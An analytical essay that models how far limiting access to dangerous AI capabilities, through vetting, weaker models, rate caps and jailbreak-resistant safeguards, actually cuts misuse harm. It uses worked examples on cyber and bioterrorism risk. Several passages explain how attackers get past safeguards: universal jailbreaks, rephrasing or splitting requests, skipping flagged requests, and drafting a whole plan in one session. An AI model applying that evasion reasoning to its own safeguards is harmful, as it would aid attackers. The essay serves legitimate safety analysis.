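# Does partial access to dangerous AI capabilities reduce harm in proportion?

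## Partial access and the assumption that harm falls in proportion

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small number of approved customers. It limited the release out of concern that the model could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands, Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). The programme's other approved customers would get the model over the following weeks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

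Partial access is any arrangement that leaves some use of a dangerous capability open, whether to fewer users, in a weaker version, in smaller amounts, behind imperfect blocking, or from a later date. Developers use it because many capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the dilemma that deploying such a model creates a risk of misuse, while withholding it forfeits the benefits. Limiting access does not always reduce harm in proportion, though it is easy to assume that half the access means half the harm. That is roughly right for some dangers, but for others, halving access removes nearly all of the harm or almost none of it.

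### Five ways to limit access

A developer can limit any of the following, and most real releases limit several at once.

- Who may use the capability. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe checks of users' identities against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists. A trusted access programme works from the other end: it gives vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted.
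- How strong a version people get. The developer might answer a risky request with a less capable model (a fallback), or build models whose abilities differ by user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tests a training method that isolates fields such as virology and cybersecurity inside one model, which would be cheaper than training a separate model for each group of users.
- How much they may use it. A rate limit caps the requests a user can send in a given period. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, proposes experiments to find out how far such caps hold back an AI agent doing cyber tasks.
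- How reliably the developer blocks misuse. The usual safeguards are training the model to refuse, banning accounts, and classifiers, which are separate automated systems that flag dangerous requests or answers. All of them leak to some degree, because users find jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to respond despite its safeguards.
- When access begins. In June 2026 OpenAI held back the general release of a new model at the request of the Trump administration, which was vetting AI products for cybersecurity risks, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

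### What a limit acts on

Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for each type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

and add up the types. Marginal risk is the expected harm with an AI system available minus the expected harm without it, given the other tools people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) made this difference the centre of its framework for judging models that anyone can download, on the ground that every kind of misuse it surveyed already existed without them. Uplift is narrower: the increase in one actor's chance of causing harm that comes from having the system. (Some writers use the word for the whole difference in expected damage. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example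 Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do.)

Suppose a hundred people a year attempt some attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $10 million in harm. Expected harm is $10 million a year. If a newly released model raises the chance of success to 4% and leads another fifty people to try, expected harm rises to 150 × 0.04 × $10 million, or $60 million a year. The marginal risk is therefore $50 million a year, while the uplift for each of the original hundred is three percentage points.

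If 75 of the 150 are barred at random, access is halved. The 75 who keep the model produce three successes on average. About fifty of those barred belong to the original hundred and try anyway, each with a 1% chance of success, which adds half a success. Expected harm is then $35 million, or $25 million above the starting point. Marginal risk has fallen by exactly half, in proportion to access.

The proportional result required the limit to change only the number of people with AI help. Those who kept the model had to benefit from it as much as before, those who lost it had to be neither more nor less dangerous than the rest, and nobody could find another way to get access. If the model is weakened instead, so that it adds 1.5 percentage points rather than three and tempts 25 people rather than fifty, expected harm is 125 × 0.025 × $10 million, or $31.25 million. Marginal risk is then $21.25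 million, about 42% of what it was. If the weaker model still tempts all fifty, 55% remains. Harm falls in proportion only when a limit scales one factor directly and leaves the others unchanged, and weakening a model usually changes at least two.

Those departures are mild compared with the ones that appear when attackers differ. Suppose the model raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point for each of ninety novices (would-be attackers with little relevant training and few resources) and by five points for each of ten skilled attackers, and that every success does the same damage. Barring fifty novices would remove half the users but only about 8% of the marginal risk, while barring the ten skilled attackers would remove a tenth of the users and about 85% of the risk. The number of people who lost access would be almost useless for estimating how much the risk fell.

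In published models, the answers to such questions are often assumptions. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, hold the number of attempts per year fixed and assume that the AI system affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

### Earlier attempts to grade risk by access

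The idea that risk depends on the degree of access predates the restricted releases of 2026. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, from a version with 124 million parameters up to one with 1.5 billion, and studied how people used it between releases. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer 2023), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites that case and defines seven levels of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one whose every component is free to download. Brammer rates the risk of malicious use as low for a closed model, low to medium when outsiders can send requests to it on the developer's servers, medium when they can also inspect parts of it, medium to high when they can download it, and high when it is fully open.

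Where research was missing, the ratings rest on a working group's judgement, and Brammer leaves the timing of release out of the scale. The bigger limitation is that the scale only ranks the levels. It supports the claim that more access brings more malicious use, but not any claim about how much harm falls when a developer moves one level down, since nobody has said how far "medium" is from "medium-high". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) has the same gap. It sorts systems into three tiers and holds that access should narrow as capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow, but does not say by how much.

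Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm a model would add under public access by an "exposure scalar" for each way of releasing it. The scalar is 1 when anyone can send requests through the developer's public interface, less than 1 for vetted access, and possibly more than 1 for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm under public access. Keeping that harm below $1 billion a year would require effective exposure of about 1.5% of the public level.

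The scalar could represent any relationship between exposure and harm if someone had measured the harm under each kind of release, but nobody has. Anterola and colleagues call the scalars their own uncited priors, offer the 1.5% as a target for auditors, and limit their strong claims to fully public access. The target therefore rests only on the assumption that harm is proportional to exposure, so that 1.5% of the exposure causes 1.5% of the harm.

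### Four shapes of response curve

The response curve shows how expected harm changes with the amount of access people get. Its shape depends heavily on how far would-be attackers already are from being able to do the damage. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this in terms of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is the money, expertise, materials and staff the actor has for reaching that point, and AI can supply some of what is missing.

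The primer does not count the steps an attacker must complete to cause harm, but a hypothetical count shows why they matter. Suppose a hundred would-be attackers would each do the same damage if they completed every step. The full model supplies ten steps and a weakened version supplies five. How much the weakened version reduces harm then depends on how many steps the attackers lack.

| Shape | Rungs the attackers lack | Reach the gate with no help | With 1 rung | With 5 rungs | With 10 rungs |
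|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Ten people lack one, ten lack two, and so on up to ten | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Threshold | Everyone lacks eight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Early saturation | Eighty lack one, ten lack four, ten lack nine | 0 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Floor | Seventy lack none, three lack one, three lack two, and so on up to ten | 70 | 73 | 85 | 100 |

Harm falls in proportion to access only if attackers are spread evenly by how far they are from being able to carry out an attack. That can happen, but there is no general reason to expect it.

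In the threshold case, the weakened model is no more useful than no model, so halving access removes all of the harm. A smaller restriction may prevent none of it. Going from ten rungs to eight removes a fifth of the help without reducing harm, but removing one more rung prevents all of the harm. In a threshold effect like this, a small change in access at one point produces a large change in harm, while changes on either side of that point make little difference.

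Early saturation is the opposite situation. Most of the harm arises from the first bit of access, so the weakened model still lets ninety people through, and even a model cut to a tenth of its strength lets through eighty. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of argument for safeguards is hard to make where someone can do significant harm with a small number of requests. (Early saturation is really a threshold that sits very near the bottom of the ladder. Whether a given limit looks excellent or worthless can come down to which side of the step it lands on.)

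The floor is the harm that remains because other tools exist. Halving access prevents 15 attacks out of 100. That is half of the 30 that depended on the model, so the reduction is proportional as a share of marginal risk, but 85 attacks still happen. Withdrawing the model altogether would leave 70. The floor can also change. If somebody publishes an open-weight model that supplies five rungs to everyone, the weakened version adds nothing to what attackers already have, whichever row of the table they started in, and weakening it further would prevent no more attacks.

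### What a limit costs legitimate users

The discussion so far has covered only harm, and if only harm mattered, the tightest limit would always be best. But nearly every limit also hinders good uses, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose judging a measure by the product of two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The targetedness ratio is the percentage by which the measure cuts the harm, divided by the percentage by which it cuts the benefit. (One sentence in their paper inverts this second ratio, but their equation is correct.) The totals cancel in the product, leaving harm prevented divided by benefit lost. If the result is above 1, the measure is worth having, setting aside what it costs to run.

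Suppose a model has 10,000 legitimate uses worth $1,000 each and ten misuses that cost $2 million each. Total benefits are $10 million and total harms are $20 million, so the value ratio is 2. A filter that stops 80% of misuses and wrongly stops 4% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 20. The filter prevents $16 million of harm and loses $400,000 of benefit, a ratio of 40, which is the product of the other two ratios.

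A cap that halves what everyone can do is much less targeted, and its value depends on the response curve. This example assumes that legitimate users lose half their benefit, or $5 million. If harm also falls by half, the cap prevents $10 million in harm and the product is 2. On the threshold curve above, it prevents all $20 million, for a product of 4. On the early-saturation curve, it prevents only $2 million, for a product of 0.4, which makes the cap worse than doing nothing. Legitimate use also has its own response curve. If most honest users never come near the cap, they lose very little, and preventing even a small amount of harm might justify it.

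Anderljung and Hazell give a shorter summary of their argument in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. They say that restricting capabilities is most warranted when the harm is especially large, when downstream measures (catching the output before it spreads, punishing the offender) do too little alone, and when the restriction can be targeted. They prefer downstream measures where possible, which tend to interfere less with ordinary use.

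The trade-off is harder in cybersecurity because some of the legitimate users are the people who prevent the harm. Anterola and colleagues set the defensive benefits of AI at zero in their main estimate and then test that choice. About 73% of their $67.9 billion total comes from phishing, email fraud and commodity malware, and if defenders' use of AI offset half of that, the total would drop to $43.1 billion. A limit that slowed defenders more than attackers could therefore raise expected harm. Some security researchers say the restrictions on OpenAI's tier for defenders already leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails taken off, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

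## How added time and effort reduce successful misuse

Most safeguards slow misuse but don't make it impossible. Someone who wants forbidden help has to find a jailbreak, open a new account when the developer bans the old one, and find another jailbreak when the developer fixes the first. Some people give up before they get any help. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues published a model for estimating how much harm this prevents, using the example of novices trying to produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

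Developers employ red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. But a developer can't decide whether to release a product just from knowing that a red team needed seven hours to get past a safeguard. The paper's model is meant to connect test results to remaining risk, according to *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, which worked on the paper.

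### From jailbreaking time to expected harm

The calculation needs seven inputs:

- a, the expected number of attempts.
- D, the expected damage from each success.
- T, the time an attacker puts into an attempt. It differs from person to person, and f_T(t) describes how common each length is.
- p_none(t), the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds without AI.
- p_pre(t), the same chance with an AI system that has no safeguards.
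- Q, the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per day to that unprotected system.
- E(r), the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

Experts on the threat estimate a, D, T and p_none using their judgement, and p_pre and Q with the help of tests of the AI system's capabilities. Only E(r) comes from attacking the safeguards. Contractors and members of the public try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records their cumulative time. Clymer and colleagues design this exercise to favour the attackers. For example, testers may start with the easiest requests, while a real novice would need the answers in a particular order.

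Risk without AI, and risk with a safeguarded system, are then

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

Each integral is an average chance of success. It takes the chance for an attempt of a given length, weights it by how common that length is, and adds up over all lengths. Multiplying by a and D then gives expected harm per year. The difference,

U = R(post) − R(none),

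is the marginal risk of the safeguarded system.

(Their printed equation for R(none) contains p_pre where p_none belongs. This must be a slip. They define p_none and then never use it, and if the printed version were right, no safeguarded system could ever add any risk, because U would always be zero or negative.)

What remains is to get p_post, the success curve with safeguards in place, from the quantities above:

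p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs 300 answers and can use five a day. With an unprotected system, that takes 60 days. If each answer also takes a tenth of a day of jailbreaking, the added time, E(300), is 30 days, and the attacker's chance of success on day 90 equals what it would have been on day 60. Safeguards shift the success curve to the right without lowering it, so an attacker with unlimited patience is just as dangerous as before.

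### The same delay against different attackers

How much harm a delay prevents therefore depends on how long attackers are willing to keep going. Suppose success takes 180 days without AI and 60 days with it, and everyone who lasts long enough succeeds. The number of successes then equals the number of attackers who last that long.

In one population, patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so about 3% of those still trying give up each day, however long they have been at it. In the other, patience follows a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Everyone in this group lasts at least just over eight days, and half of those still trying on any later day last at least twice that long. With this minimum, the two groups are equally dangerous at the start, because 135 of every 1,000 attackers in each last the 60 days they need with unprotected AI.

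| Situation | Days to success | Exponential: successes per 1,000 | Exponential: marginal risk left | Heavy tail: successes per 1,000 | Heavy tail: marginal risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no safeguards | 60 | 135 | 100% | 135 | 100% |
| Safeguards add 7 days | 67 | 107 | 79% | 121 | 84% |
| Safeguards add 30 days | 90 | 50 | 36% | 90 | 50% |
| Safeguards add 90 days | 150 | 7 | 3% | 54 | 10% |
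| Safeguards add 120 days | 180 | 2 | 0% | 45 | 0% |
| No AI | 180 | 2 | – | 45 | – |

A 30-day barrier removes 64% of the marginal risk in the exponential population and half of it in the heavy-tailed one. A 90-day barrier removes 97% and 90% respectively, so the share of marginal risk that remains is about three times as large in the heavy-tailed population. Total harm differs even more, with 7 successes per 1,000 in the exponential population and 54 in the heavy-tailed one. Most of those 54 would have succeeded without AI, so no safeguard on an AI system could have stopped them.

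The typical attacker in the heavy-tailed population is less patient than the typical attacker in the exponential one. Half of the heavy-tailed group has given up by day 16, while half of the exponential group is still going on day 20. But the effect of a long barrier depends on how many people would keep going for three or five months, so an expert who knew only how long a typical attempt lasts would wrongly expect the barrier to work better against the heavy-tailed group. The number who would persist that long is much harder to know, and in this model it comes from surveyed judgement.

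Attackers' limited patience can also produce a threshold effect. If every attacker gave up between day 70 and day 85, a barrier that adds 7 days would prevent no attacks, while one that adds 30 days would prevent all of them.

The attackers who get through a barrier are the most patient of the original population. If patience is exponentially distributed, each extra 30 days still stops 63% of the remaining attackers. In the heavy-tailed population, the first extra 30 days stop a third of the attackers, the next 30 stop a quarter of those left, and the 30 after that stop a fifth. If persistent attackers also tend to be better funded or more ambitious, average damage per success will rise as the number of successes falls, which a single figure for D does not capture.

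Barriers stop helping altogether once they cost as much time as the AI saves, which in this example is 120 days. At that point an attacker does equally well by ignoring the system. Applied literally, the equation for p_post would credit a 150-day barrier with pushing success back to day 210, a month later than with no AI at all, and marginal risk would come out negative. The sensible reading is that attackers take whichever route is quicker. (Some would waste months on a jailbreak that was never worth having. That would be a real benefit, but a developer could hardly count on it.)

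A developer who relies on the average delay can also greatly overestimate how well safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random quantity, since some attackers get past safeguards sooner than others, but their equation for p_post treats it as a single number. Suppose half the attackers find a jailbreak at once and the rest need 60 days. The average delay is 30 days, as in the table, but 56% of the marginal risk remains in the exponential population, compared with 36% when every attacker is delayed exactly 30 days. The first half face no delay, and the longer delay for the rest does not make up for it.

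AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the older one to answer requests related to biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with the newer one. That is a fortyfold improvement, but a seven-hour delay would remove only about 1% of the marginal risk in the example above. How much the safeguard reduces risk depends on how long a novice would take, which AISI expects to be far longer but did not measure. A novice who was thirty times slower than the expert and worked seven hours a day would need thirty days, and that delay would remove half the risk or more.

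### When safeguards fail suddenly

A barrier measured before release may not last. Many more people attack a deployed system than a red team could include, and one of them may publish a method that anyone can use. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues therefore keeps testing the safeguards after release, and commits to bringing risk back under a set threshold within one month of finding that risk will exceed it.

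A simulated deployment tested whether a month is quick enough. Novices begin attempts at random dates, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards stop working completely. Attackers already under way keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with unprotected AI. Averaged over many runs, risk climbs after the jailbreak and levels off at a higher rate. With the example parameters, risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

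The delay exists because harm takes work even with full AI help. In the example above, someone who starts on the day the jailbreak appears still needs 60 days. Attackers who started earlier are the more urgent problem. With a 90-day barrier, success takes 150 days, so someone on day 100 has done about two thirds of the work. The jailbreak cuts their remaining time from 50 days to 20.

Three months therefore gives a developer some room, but that period begins when the jailbreak appears, while the month allowed for fixing it begins only when the developer finds out. If detection takes six weeks, the fix arrives about two and a half months in, leaving about two weeks. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say it would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. They also assume that the jailbreak does not change how often people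 attempt an attack. That looks optimistic for a published method, since news of it could attract people who had not planned to try.

Safeguards can also be off for much longer than a month. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. The general public could not exploit this gap as it could a published jailbreak, but the gap lasted eleven months, almost four times the delay in the simulation. A red team attacking the public product would have had no reason to notice it, so a promise to respond within a month does little for the parts of a deployment that nobody is testing.

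### Does AI only save attackers time?

Clymer and colleagues rest the calculation on six assumptions:

- Novices cannot cause large-scale harm in this way in less than two weeks.
- A fixed number of attempts takes place each year, spread evenly.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- AI affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
- Attackers facing safeguards make the same requests in the same order, and merely spend longer on them.
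- Attackers aim for a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The claim that a developer can make all six estimates conservative, so that any error overstates the risk, holds for some of them, but others need more care.

AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. An increase of that size would raise a 20% chance to 54%. In a trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on the grading scheme, and those with only the internet scored 25%, although every plan still contained critical failures. This difference may not show that AI improves the quality of the work, or that the time-only assumption is false,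 even though both groups had the same two days.

That doesn't quite follow. If the internet-only group would have reached 63% after two weeks, the AI saved twelve days, and the model can represent that benefit. The assumption fails only if the group would never have reached 63%, however long they worked. Neither result shows which is true.

The answer matters a good deal for long barriers. Suppose that in the heavy-tailed population, only one in five of those who last 180 days can ever succeed without AI. Successes without AI then fall from 45 per 1,000 to 9. A 120-day barrier, which removed all the marginal risk in the table, now leaves 45 successes per 1,000 with AI, which is 36 more than without it and 29% of the original marginal risk. A longer barrier would keep reducing this risk, because AI now enables some people to succeed who otherwise couldn't, even when it saves no time.

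AI could also increase the damage done by each success. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts to estimate how AI affects cyberattacks, including their impact, such as the size of the ransom a criminal can demand. In the Clymer model, the damage per success (D) is the same with and without AI. This is probably a smaller error for a pandemic, where the damage depends mainly on what happens after release, than for extortion.

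The treatment of safeguards is more cautious. In the calculation, an attacker who has spent the time needed to evade them gets the full benefit of the unprotected system. Anthropic reports, from limited testing, that many jailbreaks degrade a model's abilities, often very significantly. If so, the calculation overstates the risk from those jailbreaks. It is about right for the best ones, because the universal jailbreaks that AISI has found produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

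### More attackers, or fewer

Estimating the number of attempts is a separate difficulty. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI have experts estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor. AI can raise both by making attacks more attractive, which draws in less sophisticated people, and faster, which lets the same people try more often. Their companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the same division to a range of cyberattacks. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) likewise separates sophisticated adversaries, who will look for a substitute if they lose access, from opportunistic ones, whose number grows as access gets cheaper.

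A developer might try to be conservative by setting *a* to the number of people who would attempt an attack with AI available, but this understates marginal risk if fewer people would try without AI. Suppose 500 people would try without AI and 1,000 with it, in the heavy-tailed population with a 30-day barrier. About 23 would succeed without AI and 90 with safeguarded AI, a difference of roughly 68. Using 1,000 in both cases raises the number of successes without AI to 45, which reduces the difference to 45. This understates the marginal risk by a third because it includes successes by 500 people who would never have started without AI. With exponential patience, the error nearly vanishes because hardly anyone succeeds without AI. Using a fixed number is therefore fairly harmless for pandemic pathogens, the case it was designed for, but much less so for cybercrime, where many attacks already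 succeed.

Safeguards may also discourage people from starting, which would push the error the other way. An attacker who expects to spend three months on jailbreaking might do something else. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works out this kind of response for a related contest, in which defenders and an attacker race to find the same software flaw. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) has the defender invest first and the attacker then choose how hard to search. If m is the rate at which defenders discover flaws and μ the rate at which they repair them, the chance of a compromise is

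p* = 1 − √(mμ/θ), or zero once mμ reaches θ.

The threshold θ equals the value of the flaw to the attacker times the productivity of the search, divided by the cost of searching. If defenders reach a quarter of the threshold, the chance of compromise is 50%. At 64% of the threshold it is 20%, and at the threshold the attacker stops searching. Below the threshold, the attacker may work harder as defences improve, to stay in the race, but the chance of success still falls.

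The formula does not carry over directly to jailbreaks, but attackers who weigh time and effort against gains could behave similarly. In the Clymer model, each attacker instead has a fixed amount of patience, and a barrier stops those who run out of it. If attackers knew in advance how long the barrier would take to get past, a long one might prevent most attempts, including some by people patient enough to succeed. However, someone who has worked on a jailbreak for two months might keep going because of the time already spent.

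The assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently is weaker than it looks, because attackers share methods. When one person publishes a jailbreak, evasion time falls for all the others at once, which is why Clymer and colleagues needed the failure simulation. This raises the average number of successes, whereas correlation between attempts would by itself change only how much that number varied from year to year.

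### Attackers who change what they ask

Assuming that attackers keep making the same requests can make safeguards look much better than they are. Safeguards block only some kinds of help, and an attacker can skip the requests they block. Suppose that of the 120 days the AI saves, 80 come from requests that no safeguard flags. An attacker who makes only those requests needs 100 days and never has to find a jailbreak. Lengthening the barrier beyond 40 days then has no further effect. The 90-day barrier now leaves 25% of the marginal risk in the exponential population instead of 3%, and 40% in the heavy-tailed population instead of 10%.

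The red-team exercise covers some of these workarounds. Testers can rephrase a request, break it into pieces or disguise it as something innocent. But they cannot skip a request and get the same knowledge elsewhere, because the developer counts only answers from its own system. To account for skipped requests, the developer would have to estimate how much of the benefit comes from help that the safeguards leave available.

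Bans and patches take time to work, so they do most against someone who has to come back repeatedly. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that someone with only a short list of requests is harder to stop this way. Anthropic expects non-experts to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it gives priority to stopping jailbreaks that work reliably across many requests. But it admits that it cannot be confident in this expectation, because someone might draw up a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help from AI. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would still reduce the risk in that case, though it is less sure by how much.

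In the worked example, that person needs one successful evasion instead of 300. If that evasion takes a day, the barrier removes about 3% of the marginal risk, however much it removes for a full series of requests. Banning the person the next morning would be too late, as would responding within the month allowed for failures, because they would already have the plan.

### Where the numbers come from

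Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think such a model is generally better than none, but they advise caution when a decision depends on its details, and the patience example suggests that many decisions would. Adding conservative assumptions doesn't fully solve this problem, because a developer that does so may burden its users unnecessarily and, in their words, risk "crying wolf".

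The success curve with AI is especially hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues find that AI gives large gains in biological knowledge, but low and uncertain gains in carrying out a complete attack. They call the evidence "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". A developer that estimated p_pre from knowledge tests could therefore get a very different curve from one that estimated it from practical work.

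Murray and colleagues deal with the uncertainty by asking experts for a best guess and a plausible range for every quantity. They then run simulations that draw from those ranges, which produces a distribution of possible annual harm rather than a single figure. They point out that an argument built from many claims needs very high confidence in each one. If ten independent claims are each 95% certain, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60%. They say this problem partly applies to their own method.

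The reliability of these ranges depends on the experts who supply them. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right number. Data on harm caused with AI remain too scarce to check the estimates directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as limited, and notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. A developer could narrow one of these gaps by timing people with no jailbreaking experience as well as its experts, which would give a direct estimate of how long safeguards delay a novice.

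## Attacks with several steps: where partial help matters and where it does not

Most serious attacks take several steps, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. Write p₁ for the chance of completing the first step, p₂ for the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and p₃ for the third in the same way. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

An attacker with a 10% chance at each step of a three-step attack has a 0.1% chance of completing it. If an AI system doubles the chance at every step, the chance of completing the attack rises to 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. If the developer blocks help with one step, the chance rises only to 0.4%. Full help adds 0.7 percentage points and partial help adds 0.3, so withholding a third of the help removes 57% of the added risk.

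Blocking two steps removes 86% of it, and blocking all three removes the rest. The first block does the most, whichever step it falls on. (Each block on its own removes 57%, and three times 57% is 171%, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk comes from help with any one step.)

The benefit of blocking AI help with one step depends mainly on how much AI raises the chance of success at each step. In a three-step attack, if AI raised each chance from 10% to 11%, blocking help with one step would remove 37% of the added risk, barely more than the proportional third. If AI raised each chance from 1% to 10%, the same block would remove 90%. The number of steps matters less. In a ten-step attack with every chance doubled, blocking help with one step removes half of the added risk, although that help is only a tenth of the total.

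### When blocking a step prevents nothing

All of this assumes that the attacker needs the help the developer withholds. Someone who is certain to manage the third step has a 1% chance of success without AI (10% × 10% × 100%) and a 4% chance with it. If the developer blocks help with the third step, the chance is still 4%.

The same thing happens if the attacker can get the help elsewhere. If a freely available model also doubles the chance of success at the third step, the attacker uses that model and succeeds 0.8% of the time, as if the developer had blocked nothing.

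A developer could easily block the wrong step, since the most alarming requests may not be the ones where attackers most need help. CSIS recommends aiming safeguards at the barrier that AI is weakening, which differs between attackers. For example, a model can write propaganda at scale, but political influence also requires an audience. Refusing to write propaganda therefore prevents very little if the requester has no audience, though it might prevent a good deal if the requester is a group that already has one.

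If an attacker cannot complete one step, neither help with another step nor a block on it makes any difference. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes a version of this argument about biological attacks. It points out that information is usually only an early stage, and that someone with better information still needs skills, materials and a laboratory, so the likelihood of an attack may remain low. The paper calls for analysis of the whole chain of steps rather than tests of models' biology knowledge.

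They were right to ask for that, but the argument is less reassuring than it sounds. Hard later steps make the total chance low, but doubling the chance at the first step still doubles the total. Better information is harmless only if a later step is truly out of reach, or if lack of information was never what held the person back. (The trials that Peppin and colleagues reviewed also used models from 2024 or earlier, so their finding of little or no uplift says nothing about current ones.)

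Differences between attackers can also change the result. Suppose ten people in a hundred can do all three steps and the rest can do none. Each step has a 10% success rate, and so does the whole attack, because the same ten people succeed at every step. If success at each step were independent, the rate for the whole attack would be 0.1%. Suppose AI then enables ten more people to do all three steps, which doubles the success rate at each step. Those ten need AI for every step, so blocking help with any one step removes all of the added risk, compared with 57% if the steps were independent. Success rates measured separately for each step would be the same whether or not the steps were independent.

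### A six-part model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied this kind of reasoning to individuals, or groups of up to five, who try to start an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. GovAI, a research organisation, published the work. The experts Righetti interviewed said that no single technical step blocks every attempt today, and that removing one would not make every attempt succeed. His model multiplies six quantities:

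- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment;
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory;
- the share of those who would also manage the practical side, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release "takes off", which he defines as killing at least 10,000 people;
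- the number of deaths if it does.

The first three inputs give the number of capable people. Multiplying by the next two gives the annual probability of an epidemic, and the last converts that into expected deaths. Righetti estimated the inputs from degree statistics, past terrorist plots, rates of other kinds of violence, interviews and a survey of experts and forecasters.

He then asked what would change if an AI system passed two tests. In one, a laboratory trial would find that AI enabled an extra 10% of STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) to make a virus within three months. In the other, STEM graduates using AI would write attack plans that judges scored at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The scenario leaves out safeguards in order to show how much they would help.

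Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) reviewed the model and gave their own figures. The table shows Righetti's medians and those of the six experts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Righetti, today | Righetti, with AI | Experts, today | Experts, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 75,000 (20,000–238,000) | 350,000 (50,000–850,000) |
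| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

For all eleven reviewers together, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti describes the reviewers' results as similar to his own, given how wide the ranges are. That is fair for the absolute estimates, but the experts' median chance triples while his rises sevenfold. The reviewers had also read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

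### Why eleven times the people means seven times the risk

In Righetti's estimates, the number of capable people rises 11-fold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Rebuilding both numbers from his inputs helps explain why.

His summary table labels the third quantity as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped" and gives 67% for biologists with laboratory PhDs, but elsewhere he gives almost the same figures as success rates. They must be success rates, because reading them as labelled gives about 230,000 capable people today, far from his 89,000. For the other two groups, the table gives 33% in one place and 26% in others. For people with no STEM degree, laboratory success today is 0.1% in some tables and 0.05% in another. Using 26% and 0.05% gives 98,000 capable people today and 1.13 million with AI, close to his results. An exact match is not possible because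 his headline figures are medians from simulations, and the median of a product generally differs from the product of the medians.

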